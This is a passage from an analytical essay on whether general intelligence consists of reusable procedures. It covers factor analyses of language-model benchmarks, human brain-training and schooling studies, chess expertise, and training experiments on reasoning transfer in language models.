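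Krakauer used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. This sum, the first component, captured 90% of the variation in the five benchmarks. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The remaining scores still correlated at 0.71 on average. If $K$ benchmarks all correlate equally at $r$, the first component's share is

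$$\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}.$$

With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.71, the general factor's share of the variance is (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5, or about 77%, matching Krakauer's result. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the share would be 20%. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the general factor. Krakauer considers the correlations among models released within a few months of each other the strongest evidence that the factor is more than a statistical effect. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and cost, and these differences would also make their scores correlate.

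The fall in his title comes from analysing each period separately. The table shows his results for four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science.

| Period | Number of models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

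Krakauer says specialisation caused the fall from 92% to 64%. In his account, every developer in the earlier period trained larger networks on more text. They then began to build models that specialise in code, use tools or reason at length before answering.

However, the 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from only four. With so few models, unrelated scores can line up by accident. With two models, any two benchmarks on which their scores differ correlate perfectly, either positively or negatively, so the first component captures all the variation. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, it would capture between half and two-thirds of the variation on average. The 64% is therefore not evidence of a weaker general factor, because four models are too few to show whether a general factor exists. Krakauer acknowledges that he couldn't run his significance test on this period. Wherever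 he could run it, the test supported only one component.

His better evidence for a decline is that the share across all five benchmarks fell from 92% to 77% between March 2023 and September 2024, with seven models on each side of the comparison. He argues that the fall shows a real divergence between models, since those within each period are only months apart. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80%, and models have less room to differ as scores approach the maximum. For example, if the variance that two benchmarks share falls from 9 to 3 while the variance specific to each stays at 1, their correlation falls from 9/10 to 3/4, even if no model has become more specialised.

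Krakauer also argues that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. After removing the first component, he found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. The removal itself would produce nearly the same average. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Each model's remainders therefore sum to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another. Five such remainders, if they vary equally, have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. All ten correlations were positive in both the original scores and the scores with the trend removed.

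The remaining correlations may be more informative. Competition mathematics scores correlated with graduate-level science scores, and school mathematics scores with programming scores. This pattern may reflect narrower abilities below the general factor, but the evidence comes from only 19 models.

### Size and other common causes

In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of weights in a model. Scores rose steeply up to about ten billion weights and more slowly after that. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.6 with size and share nothing else, they will correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the same as if each had a loading of 0.6 on *g*.

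Either view of general intelligence can explain why larger networks perform better. On the competence view, a larger network has room for more separate skills, so it does better in every domain. On the procedure view, it may learn shared procedures better or carry them out more reliably.

Similarly, a developer who collects more training text, or filters it better, will probably improve a model's performance in law, medicine and programming at once. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at, and a company that prepares its model for one has good reason to prepare it for the others. As Kearns points out, companies may also release only the models that do well in internal tests, in which case the published models aren't a random sample of the models trained.

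Kearns measured how much of the correlation is due to size, using the scores of 4,395 models with publicly available weights on 19 tasks, which included detecting sarcasm, keeping track of shuffled objects and evaluating logical expressions. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's score on each task from its size. The prediction errors had an average correlation of 0.48 between tasks, so size explains some of the correlation but not most of it. The rest need not come from shared procedures, because models of equal size can differ in the quantity and quality of their training text.

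Size was also a poor guide to performance on a new task. Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted the top fifth of scores on it in three ways. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components of the other 18 tasks, and 1.16 using a new method that combined size with factors from those tasks. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. A model's scores on other tasks evidently provide a good deal of information beyond its size.

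Kearns' new method, the "structured capabilities model", allows size to influence the underlying abilities, which in turn influence the scores. It also allows for the fact that scores have a floor and a ceiling. If $B$ is the score and $c$ is the score from guessing, the method works with

$$\log\frac{B-c}{1-B}.$$

On a test with four options, $c$ is 0.25, so going from 50% to 60% adds 0.56 to the transformed score, and going from 90% to 95% adds 0.77. The smaller gain counts for more because it halves the number of mistakes.

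With ordinary scores and no allowance for model size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns presents this as removing a dominant factor that mostly reflected size. But transforming the scores without including size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation broke up the dominant factor. The method also allows the factors to correlate, so a general factor could still underlie them.

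### Measuring the generality of one system

A general factor describes a group of models and doesn't show how general any one of them is. Suppose several models can answer questions about text but do very badly with pictures, and they differ only in size. Their scores on text benchmarks will produce a strong general factor, though none of the models is very general. A group of equally good models with broad abilities would produce no factor, because their scores wouldn't differ.

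A measure from 2021 avoids this problem by separating a system's generality from its capability. It requires a scale of difficulty for the problems. If $\psi(h)$ is the share of problems of difficulty $h$ that the system solves, its capability is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh.$$

$H$ is the average difficulty of the problems it solves, with every level of difficulty counting equally. The spread is

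$$S = \sqrt{\Psi\,(2H-\Psi)},$$

and generality is $1/S$. A system is perfectly general if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it.

On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, a system that solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none above has a capability of 5. The average difficulty of the problems it solves is 2.5, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. If half the problems at every level are algebra and half are chess, a specialist that solves all the algebra problems and no chess problems also has a capability of 5. But the average difficulty of the problems it solves is 5, so its spread is √(5 × 5) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder would be perfectly general but not very capable.

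Researchers have applied the measure to puzzles in which the solver continues a series of letters. Two simple programs that look for arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but failed on easier ones with other patterns. The programs had high capability scores but were less general than most of the 48 people who took the same test.

The result depends heavily on how researchers measure difficulty. People found Raven's matrices harder with letters than with pictures, while models tended to do worse with pictures. A model that fails on the pictures looks specialised if researchers rank the problems by difficulty for people, because it is failing on easy problems, but it looks more general if they rank them by difficulty for models.

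The measure also does not show how a system solves problems. A system with a thousand separate skills, each working only up to difficulty 5, would be just as general by this measure as one that used a single procedure in every domain.

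## Training, schooling and expertise in people

Schools long justified teaching Latin and geometry partly by claiming that hard subjects strengthen the mind in general. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested a version of this idea by having people practise estimating the areas of rectangles and then judge other sizes and shapes. The practice helped much more with the original rectangles than with anything else. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over to another task only through elements the two tasks share. Singley and Anderson later applied this principle to text editors.

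Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, take the principle that transfer depends on shared elements to predict that near transfer is common and far transfer rare. This follows only if distant tasks share few elements, and neither the principle nor Thomson's sampling model defines what counts as an element. Algebra and cooking share almost no facts, but if "split the problem into parts" is an element, practising either should help a little with the other. The principle is therefore compatible with both views of general intelligence, and experiments are needed to decide between them.

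### Cognitive training

In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practice on a memory task called *n*-back raised people's scores on a test of fluid intelligence. In *n*-back, people follow a series of items and respond whenever the current item matches the one *n* steps earlier. Intelligence tests look very different from *n*-back, so the result suggested that the training had improved something both require. Other researchers then looked for far transfer from many kinds of training, including video games, music lessons and chess.

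Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined this work in a second-order meta-analysis. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the precise ones, and a second-order meta-analysis averages the results of meta-analyses. Theirs covered 14 meta-analyses, with 332 samples and 21,968 people. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or 1.8 points on an IQ scale. It fell to 0.00 when they used only studies with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often than negative ones. The table gives some of the averages, in standard deviations, from Gobet and Sala's (2022) summary in *Cognitive Training*.

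| Training | Trainees | Uncorrected far transfer | Corrected far transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory | Adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Action video games | Adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Music | Children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess | Children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Video games with physical exercise | Older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 |

The corrected figure for chess is based on only three samples. The same scrutiny did not eliminate near transfer. In Sala and Gobet's earlier meta-analysis of children, working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations, regardless of the type of control group.

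The control group matters because people who train also expect to improve, enjoy the novelty and receive attention. Suppose everyone gains 4 IQ points from taking a test a second time, and people who believe in their training gain another 2 by trying harder. If the control group does nothing between the tests, the training appears to add 2 points, or 0.13 standard deviations. If the control group spends the same hours on another demanding activity they also believe in, both groups gain 6 points and the apparent effect disappears. Real studies show a similar pattern. Sala and Gobet found that music lessons had an average effect of 0.25 against passive control groups and 0.03 against active ones. For working-memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. These comparisons don't depend on correcting for publication bias.

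Some researchers dispute that the control group makes this difference. In 2020, Au and colleagues compared the two types of control group across many studies and found no meaningful difference in results. Gobet and Sala reply that Au and colleagues counted some studies more than once, mixed near with far transfer and left out everything published after 2016. They also think many supposedly active control groups aren't active enough. A laboratory in Padua, for instance, repeatedly found medium to large benefits from one memory programme for older adults, but its control groups often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. When another study gave the control group a demanding visual-search task, the programme produced no far transfer.

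Studies of particular programmes and groups also find little far transfer. In *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019) analysed 50 studies of a commercial memory programme and found consistently near-zero far transfer. *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults* reports small, lasting improvements on memory tasks and a very small, only marginally significant effect on reasoning. In *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, Fransen (2024) found no consistent evidence that general perceptual or cognitive training helps athletes. One of the few positive studies compared nine footballers who had trained on a commercial device with seven who hadn't. Coaches thought the nine had become better at passing, but not at dribbling or shooting.

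### Whether "brain training" is one thing

Forty-eight researchers, many of whom had run trials of brain training, objected to sweeping verdicts about it in *Improving Methodological Standards in Behavioral Interventions for Cognitive Enhancement* (Green, Bavelier and colleagues, 2019). They compare the question "Does brain training work?" to "Do drugs work?" because programmes differ in both method and aim. Some use a single laboratory task, while others use commercial games or exercises based on meditation. Some try to restore what a 65-year-old has lost, while others try to speed up a healthy 21-year-old. The researchers add that the field's lack of common standards makes studies very hard to compare, even in a meta-analysis, and they decline to judge whether the training works.

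Gobet and Sala answer that researchers can check whether training programmes differ in their effects by more than chance would produce. Studies of the same effect will disagree by chance, often by a lot. In an example they borrow from a textbook, a computer generated 30 small studies of a correlation whose true value was 0.33, and the results ranged from −0.10 to 0.56. Across the ten uncorrected averages for training programmes, chance alone should give a variance of about 0.0024. The actual variance was 0.0013, so chance alone can account for the differences between chess, music and memory training.

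This is a good answer for the groups in the analysis, but none of them had schizophrenia or a brain injury, two of the conditions Green and colleagues have in mind. The corrected averages are also strangely alike. Sampling error should give them a standard deviation of about 0.055 (the square root of 0.00302), but their actual standard deviation is 0.012. Ten averages this imprecise would rarely agree so closely by chance. The corrections for publication bias may have pulled them all towards zero. The true average could then be slightly above zero, although the uncorrected comparisons with active control groups suggest that it can't be much above.

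### What a year of school does

A training programme usually takes a few weeks, whereas school takes up much of childhood. People who stay in school longer score higher on intelligence tests, but this is partly because children with high scores stay longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, from three types of study that try to separate this from the effect of schooling itself.

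| Type of study | Comparison | Participants | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control for earlier intelligence | People with similar early scores who went on to different amounts of education | 51,645 | 1.2 IQ points |
| Change of policy | People before and after a rise in the school-leaving age | 456,963 | 2.1 IQ points |
| School-entry cutoff | Children just old enough to start school and children just too young | 107,204 | 5.2 IQ points |

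In the 1960s, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and districts made the change at different times. Researchers compared the army intelligence test scores of young men schooled under the old and new rules. Many would have stayed in school anyway, so the raw difference in scores understates the effect of a year of schooling. Researchers therefore divide the difference by the average schooling the reform added. If a reform adds 0.3 years on average and raises the average score by 0.9 points, the estimate is 0.9/0.3 = 3 points per year. The Norwegian estimate was 3.7. It applies only to people whom the law kept in school, and it is valid only if the reform affected scores in no other way.

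The cutoff studies compare children who were born a few days apart but are a year apart at school. In a study of over 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school improved scores about twice as much as a year of age. But Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no cutoff study that followed children into adulthood. The gains in the cutoff studies were also larger on tests of material that schools teach directly (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points).

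The smallest of the three estimates may still be too large. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) point out that a single childhood test is an imperfect measure. Suppose two children both score 100 at age ten and only one goes to university. She is more likely than the other to have scored below her true ability at ten, or to have pulled ahead before she was eighteen. The usual method attributes her whole advantage on the adult test to university. When Eriksson and colleagues reanalysed one of the British datasets, with 6,766 people, and allowed for this error, the estimate fell from about 0.9 to 0.4 points per year of higher education. The adult test in that dataset consisted of 23 numeracy questions, so even the 0.4 points may be a gain in numeracy rather than in intelligence.

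*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a natural experiment and estimates a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per extra year, a figure between the extremes. The method fails if the variants also affect intelligence directly, which is hard to rule out. But studies using methods with very different weaknesses all find that schooling raises test scores, and in the policy studies the effect was still present in people around 70. The policy studies also found gains on fluid tests, so school must do more than teach vocabulary and general knowledge.

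### One general gain or several specific ones

Higher scores on many tests could come from an improvement in *g*, or from separate improvements in the skills the tests measure. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tried to distinguish these explanations using data from 1,091 Scottish people, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11. At about age 70, the participants took ten tests, including tests of reasoning, memory and speed.

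If schooling works only through *g*, its effect on each test should be proportional to the test's loading on *g*:

$$\text{effect on test } i = b \times \lambda_i.$$

The estimate of $b$ was 0.15, so a test with a loading of 0.8 should show an effect of 0.12 and a test with a loading of 0.4 an effect of 0.06. Ritchie and colleagues compared this model with one that allowed schooling to affect *g* and some individual tests, and another that allowed it to affect individual tests only. The last model fitted best, and in it schooling affected seven of the ten tests, with the largest effect on memory for stories. The three tests it didn't affect all involved holding letters, digits or positions in mind, often while rearranging them.

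They concluded that education improves particular skills but not *g*. The evidence is modest, because all three models fitted the data almost equally well by the usual measures of overall fit. The participants had also left school more than fifty years earlier, so a general benefit could have faded. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's larger analysis can't settle whether education improves *g*, because most of its studies reported separate tests and didn't estimate *g*.

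Even if the Scottish study's conclusion is right, it doesn't show that school teaches a separate skill for each test. A procedure that helps with seven tests and not with the other three would produce the same pattern, and process overlap theory allows for such procedures. The study is evidence against the idea that schooling raises a single general capacity, but much weaker evidence on whether schools teach reusable procedures.

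### What chess masters remember

If practice builds general abilities, the effect should be clearest in experts. Chess players outscore other people on cognitive tests, by about half a standard deviation according to Sala and Gobet, and stronger players tend to outscore weaker ones. This is most likely because people who already do well on such tests are more inclined to take up chess and to succeed at it. When children learn chess in controlled studies, their scores on other tests rise little or not at all.

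In experiments published in 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon studied what chess practice produces. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild it from memory. After one look at a position from the middle of a real game, the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three remembered only a few. The master would have kept the advantage if it came from a better memory in general.

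Chase and Simon proposed that chess masters remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A master sees a castled king with its rook and three pawns as a single familiar pattern, while a beginner sees five separate pieces. Estimates put the number of patterns a master knows in the tens of thousands. Knowing them doesn't help with algebra, so the theory explains both why experts are so good and why their skill doesn't transfer to other fields.

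The contrast with random positions later turned out to be less sharp. Chase and Simon had tested only three people. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments and found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards. The chunk theory can explain this advantage without the general memory that the original result had ruled out. A random board contains a few familiar patterns by accident, and someone who knows more patterns will spot more of them. A computer model that learned patterns from real games also did better on random positions as its store of patterns grew, without any improvement in general memory.

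These experiments are strong evidence that chess skill depends on a large store of specific knowledge, but they don't show that players use nothing else. A master still has to search, comparing possible moves and imagining replies. Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that grandmasters didn't look much further ahead than good club players. If both search in much the same way, search can't explain why grandmasters win, even though both need it to play.

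### Thinking skills learned from other people

Chess patterns are learned and narrow, but the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that some broad mental abilities are learned too. Her model in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) is reading. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for people to have evolved genes for reading it, yet practised readers read quickly and without effort, much as if the ability were inborn. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking also develop largely through contact with other people. On her account, children acquire some of their mental mechanisms from those around them, using inherited machinery for learning and attention that is itself quite general. Many psychologists had assumed that genes supply the mechanisms and culture supplies only the information they process.

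In 2020, Heyes and colleagues extended the argument to metacognition, which includes judging how confident to be in one's own answers. Checking a result is one of the procedure view's main candidates for a reusable procedure, and if Heyes is right, one generation teaches it to the next.

Comparisons of people with and without schooling give some support to the idea that general intelligence consists of reusable procedures. In the early 1930s, Alexander Luria told farmers in Central Asia that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that a certain place is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. Many farmers who had never been to school replied that they hadn't been there and couldn't say. People with even a little schooling usually answered that the bears were white. They seem to have learned to accept a problem's premises and reason from those alone, a habit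 that is useful in algebra, in law and on almost any intelligence test.

But the unschooled farmers may have been able to reason this way and seen no point in it. In 2005, Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris gave similar problems to adults in Brazil with little or no schooling. The adults reasoned from the premises much more often when these were presented as facts about a distant planet. School may therefore teach people when to use a form of reasoning they already have. That would still be a skill useful in many subjects, though a smaller one than the ability to reason.

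In the 1970s, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tried to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. They studied the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom learned to read a local script at home, while others learned Arabic to study the Qur'an or attended English-language schools. Literacy without school brought mostly narrow benefits related to how people used it. People who wrote letters in the Vai script were better at explaining things to someone who wasn't present. School had broader effects, especially on how well people could explain their reasoning. None of these researchers decided who went to school, so some differences may have existed beforehand. The narrow benefits of literacy are what Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected, and the broader effects of school fit Heyes's proposal better.

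### What a null result rules out

Gobet and Sala draw the sweeping conclusion from the training trials that far transfer doesn't occur, and that theories based on general mechanisms are therefore wrong to predict it. They include theories of "primitive elements", the kind of small, shared operation that Taatgen's model uses.

The argument is valid, but its first premise needs a condition. Suppose an untrained test depends on a shared process to a degree $\lambda$, and training improves the process by $\Delta G$. Then, if nothing else changes,

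$$\text{far transfer} = \lambda \times \Delta G.$$

The result is zero if the two tasks share no process ($\lambda = 0$) or if they share one that the training didn't improve ($\Delta G = 0$). A trial that measures only the final scores can't distinguish these cases.

Taken at face value, the corrected figures give the average effect a standard error of about √(0.00302/10) = 0.017, so a true average above roughly 0.03 standard deviations, or half an IQ point, is unlikely. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the training can't have improved the shared process by more than about 0.07 standard deviations on average. This counts against the claim that a few weeks of practice noticeably improves a general procedure, but it doesn't exclude larger benefits for a minority. If one trainee in ten gained 0.3 standard deviations and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.03, which is too small for these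 data to rule out. Gobet and Sala argue that if some trainees benefit and the average is zero, the training must harm others, but these data can't distinguish an average of zero from one of 0.03.

A shared capacity might also be fixed. If people differ in how much they can hold in mind, the difference will affect every demanding task, even if practice can't change it. Sala and Gobet hold a similar view, since they treat intelligence, processing speed and working memory as general abilities that predict success in many fields. However, a fixed capacity, like fast nerve cells, isn't a procedure, so this reply supports the existence of general ability but doesn't show that it consists of reusable procedures.

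Alternatively, trainees may already know the general procedures. Adults have been setting subgoals and checking results since childhood, and twenty more hours may add nothing a test could detect. Suppose a school year of 900 hours raises scores by 2 IQ points and the benefit builds up evenly. Twenty hours would then add 0.04 points, and a trial would need nearly two million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The trials therefore can't rule out general procedures that people learn slowly over years.

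A fairer test would teach a procedure to people who don't yet use it, confirm that they have learned it, and then look for benefits elsewhere. Gobet and Sala describe a small example, in which researchers taught people to use mental images in the *n*-back task. The strategy helped with some new versions of *n*-back but not with memory tasks that had a different structure, even though $\Delta G$ was clearly above zero, at least for the strategy itself.

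## Training experiments on language models

Testing whether learning a new procedure improves performance on other tasks is easier with language models than with people, because researchers can train identical copies of a model differently and compare them. This avoids most of the control-group problems in brain-training trials, where groups can differ from the start and participants' expectations can affect their results.

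### Four behaviours in a number game

In the game Countdown, players add, subtract, multiply and divide a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs little mathematical knowledge, so success depends mostly on how the player searches.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning to train two models on this game. The models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, each have about three billion weights. Both started with similarly low scores and trained for 250 steps. After about 30 steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and its accuracy climbed. It finished at about 60%, and Llama at about 30%.

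The researchers suspected that Qwen already showed useful behaviours that Llama lacked. They defined four such behaviours and had another language model count them in the written answers. The examples here use the numbers above.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks a result | "30 + 3 is 33, which is not 32" |
| Backtracking | Gives up an approach that is failing | "Adding won't work, so try multiplying" |
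| Subgoal setting | Breaks the problem into steps | "First make 8 from 25, 30 and 3" |
| Backward chaining | Works back from the target | "32 is 4 × 8, so an 8 would help" |

These four behaviors are close to the procedures that supporters of the procedure view usually propose, and the last two resemble parts of means-ends analysis. Before any training on the game, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion weights, showed them more often than the small one but still seldom backtracked.

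To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues first trained the models briefly to imitate Countdown answers that a stronger model had written to display chosen behaviours. After this step, which they call priming, Llama improved as much as Qwen or more during reinforcement learning. Priming with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real answers, left Llama at about 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

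Surprisingly, Llama primed only with wrong solutions that contained the four behaviours did as well as Llama primed with correct ones. This makes sense if priming gives the model a way to search and the later rewards reinforce the searches that succeed.

In models primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. The game may be small enough for trial and error to work well, which would make planning less useful. Four numbers allow 24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets, or at most 7,680 combinations, many of them equivalent. If each guess has a 2% chance of being right, a model that makes and checks fifty guesses will succeed about 64% of the time.

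The experiment is good evidence that procedures like these help a model learn, but weaker evidence that they are general, because the priming and the test used the same game. Gandhi and colleagues therefore also gave Llama extra pretraining on mathematical web pages, rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama matched Qwen at Countdown when the pages were rich in the four behaviours, but not when the pages lacked them. The benefit transferred from the web pages to the game, though both involve arithmetic.

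Counting phrases is also an imperfect way to detect a process. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing that a result was too high and just tried the next combination. It was presumably still checking, but without writing the phrases being counted.

### Transfer to other subjects

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) later looked for benefits further from arithmetic. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, they primed the same two models with Countdown solutions written as conversations between several characters who question and correct one another. They primed other copies with correct solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning on the game, Qwen scored about 38% with conversations and 28% with monologues. After 150 steps, Llama scored 40% with conversations and 18% with monologues.

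The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach models to tell true political headlines from false ones. Models primed on Countdown conversations learned this faster than unprimed models, although the two tasks share no facts. This would be expected if a general process helps to build separate skills. But since the comparison was with unprimed models, practice in writing out any kind of reasoning might have had the same effect.

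Training on games and artificial puzzles can also improve a model's performance in mathematics. In *LIME* (2021), Wu and colleagues trained networks on strings of meaningless symbols. Each task involved a rule, the symbols to put into it, and the result, and the network had to work out one of these from the other two. The networks then did better on four sets of mathematical problems. The strings contained no mathematical facts, so the improvement could not have come from learning such facts.

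Xie and colleagues reported in *Logic-RL* (2025) that training a model on 5,000 puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth improved its results in mathematics competitions. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a model by having it play a three-card version of poker against itself, and its scores on mathematics tests rose. They found that the model divided problems into cases in mathematics as well as in poker, but that its habit of calculating expected winnings carried over much less.

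Some of these gains may come from abilities the models already had rather than skills they learned from the games. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model at random, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Qwen had evidently learned a good deal of mathematics in pretraining that almost any reinforcement learning would bring out. *Logic-RL* and *SPIRAL* both used Qwen models, so their results would be more convincing if models from other families improved as much.

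Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, studied transfer in the opposite direction, from mathematics to other subjects. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. Two copies learned to imitate a larger model's worked answers, and another learned by reinforcement. The table gives the scores in per cent, using the imitating copy that did better in mathematics.

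| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical examinations | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

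Both methods improved mathematics by similar amounts, but only reinforcement learning brought gains in every other domain tested. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern across more than 20 published models. Most models that were good at mathematics had not transferred their gains to other domains, and those trained by reinforcement learning consistently transferred more.

The untrained model's planning score of 10.7% is lower than one would expect from guessing on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the model probably often failed to give an answer in the required form. Learning to finish an answer properly could account for much of the rise to 65.4%. The average for the other three reasoning subjects rose from 36.6% to 46.2% after reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5% after imitation. Answer format may also explain part of the losses after imitation. On a test of spotting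 false statements, the score of the model trained by imitation fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, which looks more like a failure to answer as asked than a loss of knowledge.

Even so, a gain of nearly ten points from training on mathematics alone is hard to explain if the model learned only mathematics. Huan and colleagues identified the words that each model had become more likely to write. After reinforcement learning, these were mainly words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation produced a wider mixture, much of it irrelevant to the task. The network's internal activity also changed less under reinforcement learning than under imitation. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed how the model puts its reasoning together while leaving most of its knowledge alone.

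### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning changes so little, it may not create abilities at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, success in $k$ attempts, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

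$$\text{success in } k \text{ attempts} = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The model looks far better than it did before training if it has one attempt at each problem, but far worse if it has 128. Training has made it reliable at problem A, but it can no longer solve problem B.

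Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures, with models of up to 32 billion weights. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the original 32-billion-weight model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the rate with 256 attempts fell. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

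A model given hundreds of attempts may reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics. The untrained model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid argument. Results were similar in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because an answer has to pass a series of tests.

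Other papers dispute this conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that researchers should count correct reasoning instead of correct answers, and that the weaknesses of untrained models become clear on difficult new problems, where guessing rarely works. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Liu and colleagues in which longer training on new kinds of reasoning task led to solutions that the original model lacked entirely. A limit found after brief training on familiar mathematics may therefore not be permanent.

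Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A model that backtracks in one answer out of a hundred can backtrack, but someone who asks it one question will rarely benefit. Training it to backtrack whenever it gets stuck adds no new procedure but changes what the model can do in practice. The unschooled adults in Brazil who reasoned from premises about a distant planet may likewise have already had an ability they rarely used.

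Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Together with the results of Huan and colleagues, this suggests a trade-off. Imitation can teach a model new ways of solving problems but may damage unrelated skills, while reinforcement learning does less damage and improves a wider range of skills, perhaps because it mostly draws on abilities the model already has.

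### Learning to combine skills

Reinforcement learning might still create new abilities by combining old skills. Suppose a model knows one function that reverses a word and another that doubles each letter. Applying the first to "cat" gives "tac", and applying the second to that gives "ttaacc". The model may be unable to apply one function after the other, even though it knows both.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with made-up functions on strings of letters, which the model could not have seen in pretraining. They first taught it the single functions, then rewarded it for correct answers to combinations. Yuan and colleagues report that the model learned to work out new combinations, including longer chains than any in its training. The skill also carried over to a different task without practice in combining there, as long as the model already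 knew that task's separate parts. Training the model to imitate answers from the same data had none of these effects. A comment published with the paper adds that when the models get many attempts, the trained model's lead shrinks on easy problems but grows on hard ones, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a learned procedure can work in more than one domain. The model got better at combining information in general, and it drew that information from a separate store of facts about each task.

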